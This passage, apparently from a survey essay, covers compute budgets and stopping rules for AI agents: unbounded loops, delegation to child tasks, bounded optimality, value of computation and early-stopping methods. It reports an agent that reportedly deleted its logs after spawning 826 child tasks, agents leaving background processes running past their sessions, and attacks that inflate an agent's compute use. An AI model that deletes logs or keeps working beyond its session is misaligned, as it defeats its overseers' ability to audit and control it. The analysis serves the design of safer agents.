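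A limit also has to cover the right loop. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, and a second program checks its work and restarts it whenever the work fails. The limit applies to each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts. A reviewer who searched the code for "max" would find the turn limit and might wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents loop. Hou and colleagues looked for loops that could run for ever, without observing any that did. They also left out cases where the code looks sound but the agent makes no progress, such as the repeated file edits that Bai and colleagues recorded.

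Agents can start work that continues after the conversation ends. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes agents that left background processes running with no condition for ending them. A limit on turns doesn't stop these processes, because the agent's turn is already over. Agents can also use up compute by handing parts of a job to copies of themselves as child tasks. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a coding agent turned one prompt into 826 child tasks in July 2026, with no spending cap or alert in place. The $78,000 figure is an estimate, and the agent reportedly deleted most of the logs, so the report is weak evidence for the details.

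Such numbers could arise from child tasks, because a small increase in how readily an agent delegates can make a modest job enormous. If each task starts m further tasks on average, the expected number of descendants is m + m² + m³ and so on. For m below 1, this adds up to m/(1 − m), so an average of 0.9 gives nine descendants. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

### The accounting agent

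A financial-services company lost about $50,000 to a retry loop in less than an hour, according to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) describes the sequence of events in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

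The company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record by brute force, making more than 15,000 expensive calls before anyone caught it. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

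Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, so the calls probably ran in parallel. The average cost was about $3.30 a call, which would buy 750,000 tokens of uncached input at the price Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5. Formatting one record normally takes far less input than that, so the bill may well include paid services other than the model. If it does, a limit on tokens alone would have missed part of the cost.

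Churchill blames the agent's response to failure. It kept retrying when the tool's error should have led it to stop and ask a person for help. Retrying makes sense when a fault is temporary, such as a briefly busy server, but a corrupted record stays corrupted however many times the agent tries. Churchill also observes that testing the agent against attackers wouldn't have revealed the problem, since there was no attack. A test with damaged records might have revealed it.

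### Agents that wait for or simulate each other

Two agents can form a loop even when each behaves reasonably. If each answers every message it receives, they can thank each other indefinitely. Fourteen of the loops that Hou and colleagues found were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. *λ<sub>A</sub>* (2026), which describes agents using mathematical logic, classes a group chat as unbounded if it has neither a turn limit nor an agreed phrase that ends it. The paper found an explicit limit on iterations in 86 of 663 agent configurations from GitHub, though others may rely on limits built into their framework.

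Game theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two programs each decide what to do by simulating the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code. An appealing program would simulate how the opponent's program acts against it, then make the same move. But if both players submit that program, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

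Counting the levels of simulation is not simple, because each simulated copy starts from the beginning with the same input as the original and has no way to tell how deep in the chain it is.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), is to make the program cooperate without simulating anything with a small probability e. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, every level of the chain has a chance e of ending it. The chain reaches at least k simulations with probability (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>, so the expected number is:

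(1 − e) + (1 − e)² + (1 − e)³ + … = (1 − e) / e

With e at 0.05, this comes to 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other.

With this fix, however, the program will occasionally cooperate with an opponent that always defects. With the payoffs above, that opponent earns 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. It would earn 3 by cooperating, so defecting still leaves it worse off. Reducing e to 0.01 would lower the defector's average to 1.04 but raise the expected number of simulations to 99.

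A chain can run longer than the expected number of simulations. With e at 0.05, about 1% of chains reach 90 simulations or more, and no fixed limit covers every chain. The result also depends on each program running at most one simulation. If each ran two whenever it chose to simulate, it would start 2(1 − e) simulations on average. As with child tasks, the expected total would be infinite unless e were greater than one half.

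### What can be known in advance

No method can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will finish, so checking agents before running them can't always identify those that never will. Alan Turing proved the essential result, now known as the undecidability of the halting problem, in 1936.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a perfect test that could read any program and correctly report whether it will ever finish. A programmer could then write a program that applies the test to its own code and does the opposite. The program loops forever if the test reports that it will finish, and stops if the test reports that it will loop forever. The test is wrong in both cases, so a perfect test can't exist.

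An agent that can write and run code can run any program, so no perfect test exists for agents either. A real computer has finite memory, so the question is answerable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to check. The more immediate obstacle in practice is that what an agent does depends on results it hasn't yet received. No one could have told from the accounting agent's code that a particular record would be corrupt.

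Turing proved that no test can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a test can still work for many programs. Hou and colleagues' program checks whether each loop in an agent's code has a limit that doesn't depend on the model's output, which is easier than determining whether the agent will stop. 92% of its warnings were correct. An agent that gets no warnings may still have an unlimited loop, because the program misses loops that aren't visible in the code.

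A program outside the agent can guarantee that a run ends by counting calls and stopping at a fixed number, without predicting whether the run would end by itself. This limit also gives a maximum cost before the work begins. Suppose an agent can make 50 calls, each reading up to 200,000 tokens and writing up to 10,000. At the uncached prices for Opus 5.5, each call costs at most 88 cents for input and 22 cents for output, so the whole run can cost at most $55 in model fees. If each call could also start a child agent with the same allowance, but the children couldn't start agents themselves, the maximum would rise by another $2,750.

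## Choosing what a budget should achieve

Limits of 50 and 500 calls both guarantee that a run will end, so an agent's owner needs another standard for choosing between them. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several, which can lead to different budgets for the same agent, especially when an attacker supplies some of its tasks.

### Why perfect rationality cannot be the standard

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This definition ignores the computation needed to find that action. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, is an extreme example. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that the ideal version of AIXI maximises its expected reward without counting its own computation.

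Real agents use resources to compute, and sometimes the best answer isn't worth the resources needed to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the standard theory requires the person to work it out, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

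For some problems, finding the best answer takes more computation than anyone has. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to compare, and adding a 21st city multiplies that number by 20. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist Herbert Simon used this problem to argue that a theory of rational choice should recommend good procedures, because prescribing a solution is pointless if no practical procedure can find it.

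*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. By that standard, an agent that stops after a sensible search has made no mistake, even if another hour would have produced a better answer.

### Good enough, or best after costs

Simon had already proposed a way to choose without finding the best option, which he later named satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the least acceptable result, and takes the first option that reaches it. In an example from *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), a person selling a house for at least $15,000 receives offers one at a time and takes the first that meets that price. In chess, Simon estimated that 16 moves allow about 10<sup>24</sup> lines of play. By looking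 for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he reduced the search to fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

A coding agent satisfices if it stops at the first repair that passes the tests. This saves computation, but the result is only as good as the tests. The agent may also never find an acceptable answer, for example when a question lacks a necessary fact. Simon expected people to lower their aspiration level when satisfactory options proved hard to find. An agent with a fixed aspiration level needs another rule for stopping, as the OverServe attack showed.

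The statistician I. J. Good kept the aim of maximising, but defined "type II rationality" (1971) as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". An agent following this rule would usually guess in Savage's bet. Psychologists apply a similar idea to people in resource-rational analysis, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes recent efforts to extend it to training language models.

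*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, dating from 1987) shows how the harm from delay can change which method is best. In its example, a computer in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient has a certain condition before it decides on an expensive treatment. The estimate becomes more precise as the computer works, but the patient is struggling to breathe, so the answer loses value with each moment of delay. The net value rises and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak.

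Horvitz then compares two methods of estimation. One improves slowly but eventually becomes more precise, while the other simplifies the problem and improves quickly at the start. The slower method is better while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient suddenly gets worse, delay does more harm and the quicker method becomes better. Under still greater time pressure, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be better than either.

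### The regress

Good's standard creates a new problem, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Deciding how much effort to put into that decision would take thought too, and so on without end.

Each level of checking adds to the cost of running an AI agent, because a separate call to ask whether to continue makes the model re-read its context. Asking whether that check is worthwhile would cost about the same again. One level can still be worthwhile. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent with an explicit step for choosing what to work on, across three models and four benchmarks. The step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, though the paper concludes that choosing becomes a task in itself as runs grow longer.

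Horvitz recognised the regress in deciding how to decide and proposed limiting the effort spent on such decisions, with limits found by experiment or rule of thumb. That works in practice, but it doesn't explain why it is rational to stop at a particular level. Han-Ti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, identifies this as the central question.

Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) continues the regress beyond every finite level and shows mathematically that the result is a model of all the options the agent perceives, including every way of refining its perceptions. In that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing optimally. But this doesn't determine when a running agent should stop.

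### Choosing a whole program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. They begin with an agent function, f, which gives the agent's action at each moment based on everything it has observed so far. That action may be to do nothing while the agent is still thinking.

A machine M can carry out only some of these functions, because a program has to produce each action in time. Russell and Subramanian call the ones it can carry out feasible:

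Feasible(M) = all functions f that some program l produces when it runs on M

Many functions that a computer could eventually calculate can't be calculated in the time available. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on time.

To compare programs, the designer needs a class of environments, E, and the probability p(e) of meeting each environment e in it. The value of program l on machine M is its average result:

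V(l, M, E) = sum over all e in E of p(e) × V(l, M, e)

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value among all functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest value among those that M can run:

l<sub>opt</sub> = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

At least one such program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of program memory playing tournament chess. At least one of the programs that fit must have the best expected score, though nobody knows which.

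The regress stops because V already accounts for the time spent on every kind of thinking. A program that spends a third of its time deciding what to think about has less time for everything else, and this affects its results. The designer therefore doesn't have to justify each level of thought separately. Finding the program takes effort, but the designer does this before the agent starts work and can spread the effort over every later task. David Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) describes a similar strategy in philosophy, which judges behaviour by the deliberation that produced it.

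For a language-model agent, the program includes the model, the harness, the stopping rule and the budget. A budget is therefore good if the agent does well with it across the expected range of tasks. One run that the budget cut off just before it would have succeeded is not evidence that the budget is bad.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. It must act before the next letter arrives, and the arrival time is unpredictable. It can run several recognition rules in turn, and when the next letter appears it uses the best result so far.

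The most accurate rule may be a poor choice if it is slow. Suppose a rule must finish before the next letter arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten seconds. A rule that takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7 finishes in time on 30% of letters, for an expected quality of 0.21. A rule that takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5 finishes in time on half of them, for an expected quality of 0.25.

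In their main simulation, Russell and Subramanian used 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, where slower networks were more accurate. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. Both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. Running a quick network first gave the machine a result to use if the next letter came early. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

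When the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate rule that finishes in time. When each second carries a fixed penalty instead, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty. Running a sequence of rules helps only when the deadline is uncertain.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A program that is best on one machine may not be best on a slightly faster one. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors and comparing how running time grows with the size of the input. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. In its worst-case form, a program l has this property if there is a number k such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above some threshold:

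V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

Here V\* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. So the program needs only a fixed speed-up to match any rival's worst-case result in sufficiently complex environments. An average-case form compares expected values instead. The definition speeds up the machine, rather than giving the program more time, because these programs control their own running time.

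This weaker standard is easier to meet. Russell and Subramanian construct a single program that meets it for a family of deadlines, though the construction can require a machine four times as fast. For someone paying by the token, a factor of four could mean four times the bill. Because the standard ignores constant factors, an agent could also still meet it after an attack quadrupled its reasoning. Asymptotic bounded optimality can help a designer compare methods as tasks grow, but it can't determine how large a budget should be.

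### Finding the program and knowing the tasks

Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian prove that an optimal sequence for the mail sorter can run its networks in order of increasing quality, but with 40 networks that still leaves about a trillion possible sequences. They find the best one by dynamic programming, which builds long sequences from the best shorter ones and needs on the order of a million steps. This works because the sorter is so simple, and they accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger range of programs. Nobody could search every possible combination of model, prompt and harness.

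An owner can still test a few candidates and choose the one with the highest score. If every measured score is within 0.02 of the true one, the chosen program is at most 0.04 worse than the best candidate, because the owner may have overrated the chosen program and underrated the best one by up to 0.02 each. Russell and Subramanian use this reasoning to bound the loss when the sorter has to learn the quality of its rules.

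The definition also assumes that the designer knows which tasks the agent will meet and how often. The mail-sorting results, for example, depend on a known pattern of arrivals. Russell and Subramanian consider it too restrictive to assume that the environment stays the same, since an agent that learns may change the tasks it meets later. Even a stable mix of tasks can be hard to measure, because a small sample may miss the few sessions that use enough compute to raise the average.

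### When the tasks depend on the program

An adversary makes this problem worse by responding to the program the owner chooses. A cap on reply length, for example, encourages attacks that use many replies. The fixed probability p(e) then becomes p(e | l), the probability of meeting environment e when the owner runs program l. The best program still exists in principle, but to find it the owner has to predict how attackers will react to each candidate, and past records cover only their reactions to the program already in use.

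Suppose an owner has two programs, each scored from 0 to 1. The score reflects both the finished work and the compute used to produce it, because an attack can waste a budget without making the answer worse.

| Program | Ordinary tasks | Under attack | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

**Expected value** depends on the proportion of tasks under attack, q:

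A: 0.80(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.80 − 0.70q

B: 0.76(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.76 − 0.26q

B gains 0.40 over A on each attacked task and loses 0.04 on each ordinary one, so its gain on one attacked task offsets its loss on ten ordinary ones. A therefore has the higher average when q, the share of tasks that are attacked, is less than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

If the attack rate stayed at 2%, A would average 0.786 and B 0.755. But attackers gain more by attacking A. If choosing A led them to raise the rate to 20%, its average would fall to 0.66, and an owner who had relied on the old rate would have chosen the wrong program.

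**The worst-case standard** compares only each program's lowest score, so an owner who uses it picks B whatever the attack rate. In a 1955 paper, Simon calls this rule "max-min" and notes that it doesn't use probabilities. The owner therefore doesn't need to predict the attack rate, but does need to know what the worst attack is. B's score of 0.50 covers only tested attacks, and an attacker who studies B may find a better one. If the owner counts every conceivable attack, all programs may score too close to zero for the owner to choose between them by this standard.

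**Regret** is the difference between a program's score and the best score available in the same conditions. A's regret is 0 on ordinary tasks but 0.40 under attack, whereas B's largest regret is 0.04. Choosing the program with the smallest maximum regret therefore also favours B.

The two cautious standards can lead to different choices. A program C that gives up on most tasks almost immediately might score 0.20 with or without an attack. If A and C are the only options, C is the better choice under the worst-case standard, because its lowest score is 0.20 and A's is 0.10. A is the better choice under the regret standard, because its largest regret is 0.10 and C's is 0.60. A also has the higher average score unless attacks hit more than about 86% of tasks.

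Regret has its own weakness because it depends on the alternatives. A's largest regret is 0.10 when C is the only other option and 0.40 when B is available.

Researchers already use related measures for agents. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) compares the effort an agent uses with the minimum that would have been enough, so an agent might be rated as using five times the necessary effort. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by how far its success rate may fall below an optimal agent's, for goals up to a certain complexity. Both measures require knowing the best possible result, which is easier to establish on a prepared test than in live use.

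### Which standard to use

Expected value is a reasonable standard when the owner has measured the mix of tasks, attackers have little influence over that mix, and no single failure does much harm. An agent that works only on a company's own files might meet these conditions. This standard gives honest users the best service in normal conditions, but they bear the loss if attacks become common.

A's advantage is small, so measuring it takes many test tasks. If the scores are success rates, the owner would need at least 1,500 tasks per program to measure each rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. B's advantage under attack is much larger, so a few dozen attacked tasks would probably be enough to detect it.

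The worst-case standard makes more sense when attackers can try repeatedly and one failure could do serious harm. An agent that can change live billing records is a good candidate. The protection lowers honest users' scores on ordinary tasks, even if no attack ever comes. Choosing B instead of A lowers them by 0.04, or 5%. If C were the only alternative to A, the same standard would select C, which lowers them by 0.60, or three quarters, and raises the score under attack by only 0.10.

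Minimizing regret suits an owner who can't estimate the attack rate well but can list the realistic alternatives. It limits how much honest users can lose to excessive caution, because poor service on ordinary tasks also counts as regret.

An owner can also combine optimising with satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from machine learning, in which a designer might maximise accuracy while keeping the false alarm rate and running time acceptable. For a budget, the owner could choose the program with the best score on ordinary tasks among those that score at least 0.40 under attack. That program is B, but with a minimum of 0.10 it would be A. B scores 0.04 lower than A on ordinary tasks, so honest users get worse results under the stricter minimum.

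The owner can also use different programs for different sources of work. If attackers are behind 1% of internal tasks and 15% of tasks that involve the open web, program A has the higher average on the internal tasks and program B has the higher average on the open-web tasks. This holds only while attackers can't get their material into the internal tasks.

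## Deciding when more thinking is worth its cost

Once an owner has decided what a budget should achieve, the agent still needs a rule for when to stop during a task. The basic rule is to keep computing only while some available computation has a positive value. Calculating exact values is rarely practical, so agents rely on estimates, which an attacker may be able to influence.

### The value of a computation

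Suppose an agent has beliefs b about how good its options are. If it had to act now, it would choose the option with the highest expected utility. A computation c, such as running a test, would change its beliefs to b′ and might change its choice. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of that computation as:

VOC(c, b) = E[max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a) | b′] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a) | b]] − cost(c)

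The outer E averages over the possible results of the computation. The two terms inside it are the expected utilities of the best action after the computation and the best action before it. If no result could change the agent's choice, the benefit is zero and the computation's net value is negative, because it still has a cost.

This formula covers a single computation. The full definition, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991, also accounts for what the agent does next. *Learning to select computations* gives a version that assumes the agent performs c and then continues in the best possible way, and that subtracts the cost of the whole sequence from the improvement.

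Hay and colleagues express the full problem as a metalevel Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In the metalevel version, the state is the set of results computed so far, and the actions are to run another computation or to stop. Each computation costs c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the option that then looks best. If N is the number of computations it runs, a stopping rule is worth:

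E[expected utility of the best option at the end − c × N]

One of their examples applies to an agent choosing between two methods. Method A works half the time. Method B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Suppose success is worth $1 and a trial of B costs half a cent. Without any trials, either method has an expected value of 50 cents. If the agent could learn B's true rate before choosing, it could expect 58.3 cents, so perfect information is worth 8.3 cents.

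Hay and colleagues prove that the best rule's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, which is about 17 trials here. The best rule here is to keep testing until B's successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 trials on average.

However, the number of trials has no maximum. Whenever successes and failures are equal, they have a 4 in 9 chance of being equal again two trials later, so about one run in 3,300 is still undecided after 20 trials. Even an optimal stopping rule therefore doesn't replace a hard limit.

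### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is the one-step or "myopic" rule, under which the agent continues only if the next computation is expected to add more value than it costs. In the example, the first trial of B meets this test because it adds 2.8 cents of expected value and costs half a cent. If it succeeds, a second trial can't change the decision to use B, since a failure would only bring B back level with A. The one-step rule therefore stops after one trial, with a net gain of 2.3 cents. The best rule gains 3.2 cents because it accounts for the chance that several more trials together will change the choice.

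*Learning to select computations* describes an emergency manager who uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. If one simulation can't give enough confidence to leave people where they are, but two or more could, a one-step rule assigns no value to the first simulation and the manager runs none.

Hay and colleagues show that the one-step rule can make an agent stop too early but never continue too long. They also show that stopping now is optimal if the rule would have the agent stop both now and at every point it could reach later. This happens, for example, when each computation helps less than the one before and uses at least as many resources.

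In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) called their single-step assumption "untenable in general". A program based on that assumption still soundly beat a standard search program at Othello while examining far fewer positions.

The one-step rule can lose a lot of utility on other problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, by Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, tested stopping rules on a program that gradually improves a salesman's route through 50 to 90 cities. With performance data gathered in advance, the one-step rule lost 34% to 57% of the achievable utility, and a rule that looked further ahead lost 2% to 4%.

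An agent can also learn to approximate the value of a computation more closely. The true value usually lies between the computation's one-step value and the value of perfect information, so *Learning to select computations* trains a rule that mixes the two. On a task of deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the learned rule came within 5.2% of the best possible score. It beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36% wherever more than one observation was worthwhile.

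### Giving up on a task that may be unsolvable

The one-step rule works well for an agent that can't tell whether its task is solvable. Suppose a solved task is worth $1 and 1,000 tokens cost 3 cents. One task in ten is impossible. The agent solves the others at a constant rate of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, so they take 5,000 tokens on average.

Each token that passes without success makes it more likely that the task is impossible. If u is the share of unsolvable tasks, the probability that a task is solvable after t thousand tokens without success is:

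p(t) = (1 − u)e<sup>−0.2t</sup> / ((1 − u)e<sup>−0.2t</sup> + u)

The term e<sup>−0.2t</sup> is the fraction of solvable tasks that would still be unfinished. Multiplying p(t) by 0.2 and by $1 gives the expected gain per 1,000 tokens at that point:

| Tokens without success | Probability of being solvable | Expected gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18 cents |
| 5,000 | 77% | 15 cents |
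| 10,000 | 55% | 11 cents |
| 15,000 | 31% | 6 cents |
| 19,700 | 15% | 3 cents |

At about 19,700 tokens, the expected gain from more thinking has fallen to its cost, and the agent should give up. Stopping there abandons 2% of solvable tasks. The 59 cents already spent don't affect the decision, because the agent can't recover them. Stopping at this point is exactly optimal, because the probability of success can only keep falling while the agent has not succeeded.

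Suppose attackers submit impossible tasks until these make up half of the total. The agent then starts with a 50% probability that a task is solvable, instead of 90%. Using the same calculation, it gives up at about 8,700 tokens and abandons 17.6% of solvable tasks.

The rule is still optimal for the owner, but honest users whose tasks need more than 8,700 tokens get nothing. The owner could protect these users by keeping the old stopping point, but the average net value per task would fall from 22 cents to 12. Better calculation can't remove this conflict unless the agent finds another way to tell solvable tasks from impossible ones. If more than 85% of tasks are impossible, the expected gain is below the cost from the start, so the rule rejects every task.

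These figures depend on the agent knowing the solution rate and the share of impossible tasks. For a related problem, *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) shows how to construct the best rule for monitoring a task from a model of its running time, cost and payoff. It also shows that a program without such a model can learn the same rule from experience. People may do something similar when they try to remember a name. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* describes research that treats the feeling of knowing as a signal for whether to keep searching memory or give up.

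### Setting the stopping point in advance or checking along the way

The impossible-task example has only two outcomes, but many tasks produce answers that improve gradually. An owner can describe that improvement with a performance profile. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, define it as Pr(q | t), the probability that an algorithm produces an answer of quality q after running for time t. The owner also needs a utility function U(q, t), which is often the value of the answer minus the cost of the time.

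The simplest approach, known as fixed allocation, chooses one running time before the work begins:

t\* = the time t that maximises the sum over q of Pr(q | t) × U(q, t)

This works well when the algorithm's progress is predictable. Otherwise, an owner can do better by checking the run's progress. That requires a dynamic profile, which gives the probability of reaching quality q′ after a further period Δt if the current quality is q.

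Hansen and Zilberstein use dynamic programming to turn this profile into a complete set of instructions. They begin at the last permitted moment, when the agent must stop and the value is simply U(q, t). They then work backwards, comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing at each earlier moment:

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and the sum over q′ of Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt)

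This rule avoids the one-step rule's mistake because its value of continuing includes every later chance to stop. It produces a table, computed before the work starts, that lists "stop" or "continue" for each combination of quality and time. During the task, the agent only has to look up the answer, so it avoids the regress of deciding how to decide.

Looking up an entry takes little compute, but measuring the current quality may take much more. Hansen and Zilberstein subtract a penalty C each time the agent checks, and the instructions also specify how long to work before the next check. The best plan is often somewhere between checking constantly and never checking.

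Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and the agent can't tell that it has succeeded until it runs a check. A 2-cent check would cost about as much as re-reading 100,000 tokens of cached context.

| When the agent checks | Cost of each check | Gives up after | Average net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 9,000 tokens | 48 cents |
| Every 1,000 tokens | 2 cents | 16,000 tokens | 55 cents |
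| Every 3,000 tokens | 2 cents | 18,000 tokens | 60 cents |
| Continuously | Free | 19,700 tokens | 69 cents |

An agent that never checks whether it has solved a task wastes tokens after solving it. Checking every 1,000 tokens prevents most of that waste, but the checks cost about 12 cents per task. Among fixed intervals in whole thousands of tokens, 3,000 best balances wasted tokens against the cost of checking.

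*Decentralized Decision Making with Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2010) extends the method to several agents working on parts of one problem. Each agent can check its own progress or spend resources to have everyone share theirs. Finding the best joint plan is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Part of the difficulty is that a choice can look sensible to each agent but be bad for the group. In one of the paper's examples, each agent follows a simple rule based only on its own progress, and the group does worse than if every agent always stopped immediately.

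Svegliato and colleagues note that building a performance profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and that the owner must repeat this work whenever the algorithm, the problem or the system changes. For a language-model agent, each new model or revised prompt could make the old profile inaccurate.

Their alternative predicts the rest of a run by fitting a curve to the quality measured at each check so far in that run. On the traveling salesman problems, looking ahead along this curve lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable utility, while the equivalent method with a profile lost more. But the curve assumes a regular pattern, such as rapid early gains that later level off, and an agent searching for a bug may make no visible progress for an hour before finding it.

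In *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning. A neural network learns from many practice runs when to stop and how to adjust the algorithm as it works. The network can also take in details of the problem and the algorithm's internal state, since quality and elapsed time alone are often not enough to predict what will happen next.

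### Stopping rules for language models

De Sabbata and colleagues apply the value of computation when they train a model. Their method, RaM, rewards a chain of thought z on question x, whose correct answer is y, according to:

reward = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. The constant γ sets the penalty for each token. For each question, the model writes four chains of thought, and the training program keeps those that score above their average. It then trains the model on them. It runs this process for five rounds.

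The table compares RaM with worked examples in the prompt and with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any reasoning that reaches the correct answer, regardless of length. The scores are averages over sets of science, common-sense, arithmetic and logic questions. Accuracy is rescaled to make the sets comparable.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
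| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. RaM's accuracy gains over STaR are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The RaM models also adjusted the length of their reasoning, which was up to 50% shorter on questions the original model could answer without any reasoning.

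These are small models from 2024 with reasoning chains of a few hundred tokens, so the results are weak evidence about agents that reason for tens of thousands. The reward also depends on the correct answer, which is available during training but not in use. The trained model has learned how much reasoning tended to be worthwhile on similar-looking questions, and doesn't calculate the value of each further step.

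Other methods leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that decides when to end its reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) builds on the observation that a model often keeps reasoning long after it reaches its final answer. The researchers found where that answer first appeared in many chains of thought and trained a small predictor to recognise that point. This cut response time by more than half. The predictor looks for the answer the model would eventually have given, right or wrong, so the method removes overthinking but doesn't correct mistakes. It also may not help with an impossible task, where the model may never settle on an answer.

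*Conformal Thinking* (2026) deals with this case by stopping when the reasoning "is not becoming (sufficiently) more confident", as well as when the model is confident enough. It chooses both thresholds by risk control, a statistical method that uses sample problems to keep a chosen error rate below a set limit. The guarantee is "finite-sample", meaning that it holds for the number of samples actually used, not just with unlimited data.

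*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its program can commit to the current answer, or abstain and pass the problem to a fallback if the problem looks unsolvable within the full budget. It decides using an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays statistically valid however often the program checks it. An ordinary statistical test repeated after every step will eventually give a false alarm. The evaluation also counts the tokens used to question the model along the way, which Hansen and Zilberstein would treat as the cost of monitoring.

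Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use words that express uncertainty to decide when a model should stop reasoning. One method models the gaps between these words and tests, as the text grows, whether to stop. Another limits the probability of stopping too early on well-posed questions, with a finite-sample guarantee. They found gains in efficiency and reliability, especially in mathematics.

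Xie and colleagues' second guarantee protects honest users in a way that maximising expected value doesn't, because it covers only well-posed questions and so isn't weakened by adding ill-posed ones. In the impossible-task example, a promise to abandon no more than 2% of solvable tasks would keep the stopping point at about 19,700 tokens even if half the tasks were impossible. The owner would pay for the attack, at about 10 cents per task, and honest users would see no difference.

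Such guarantees generally assume that new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds, which isn't true of a legitimate question with a decoy attached.

### When an attacker shapes the estimate

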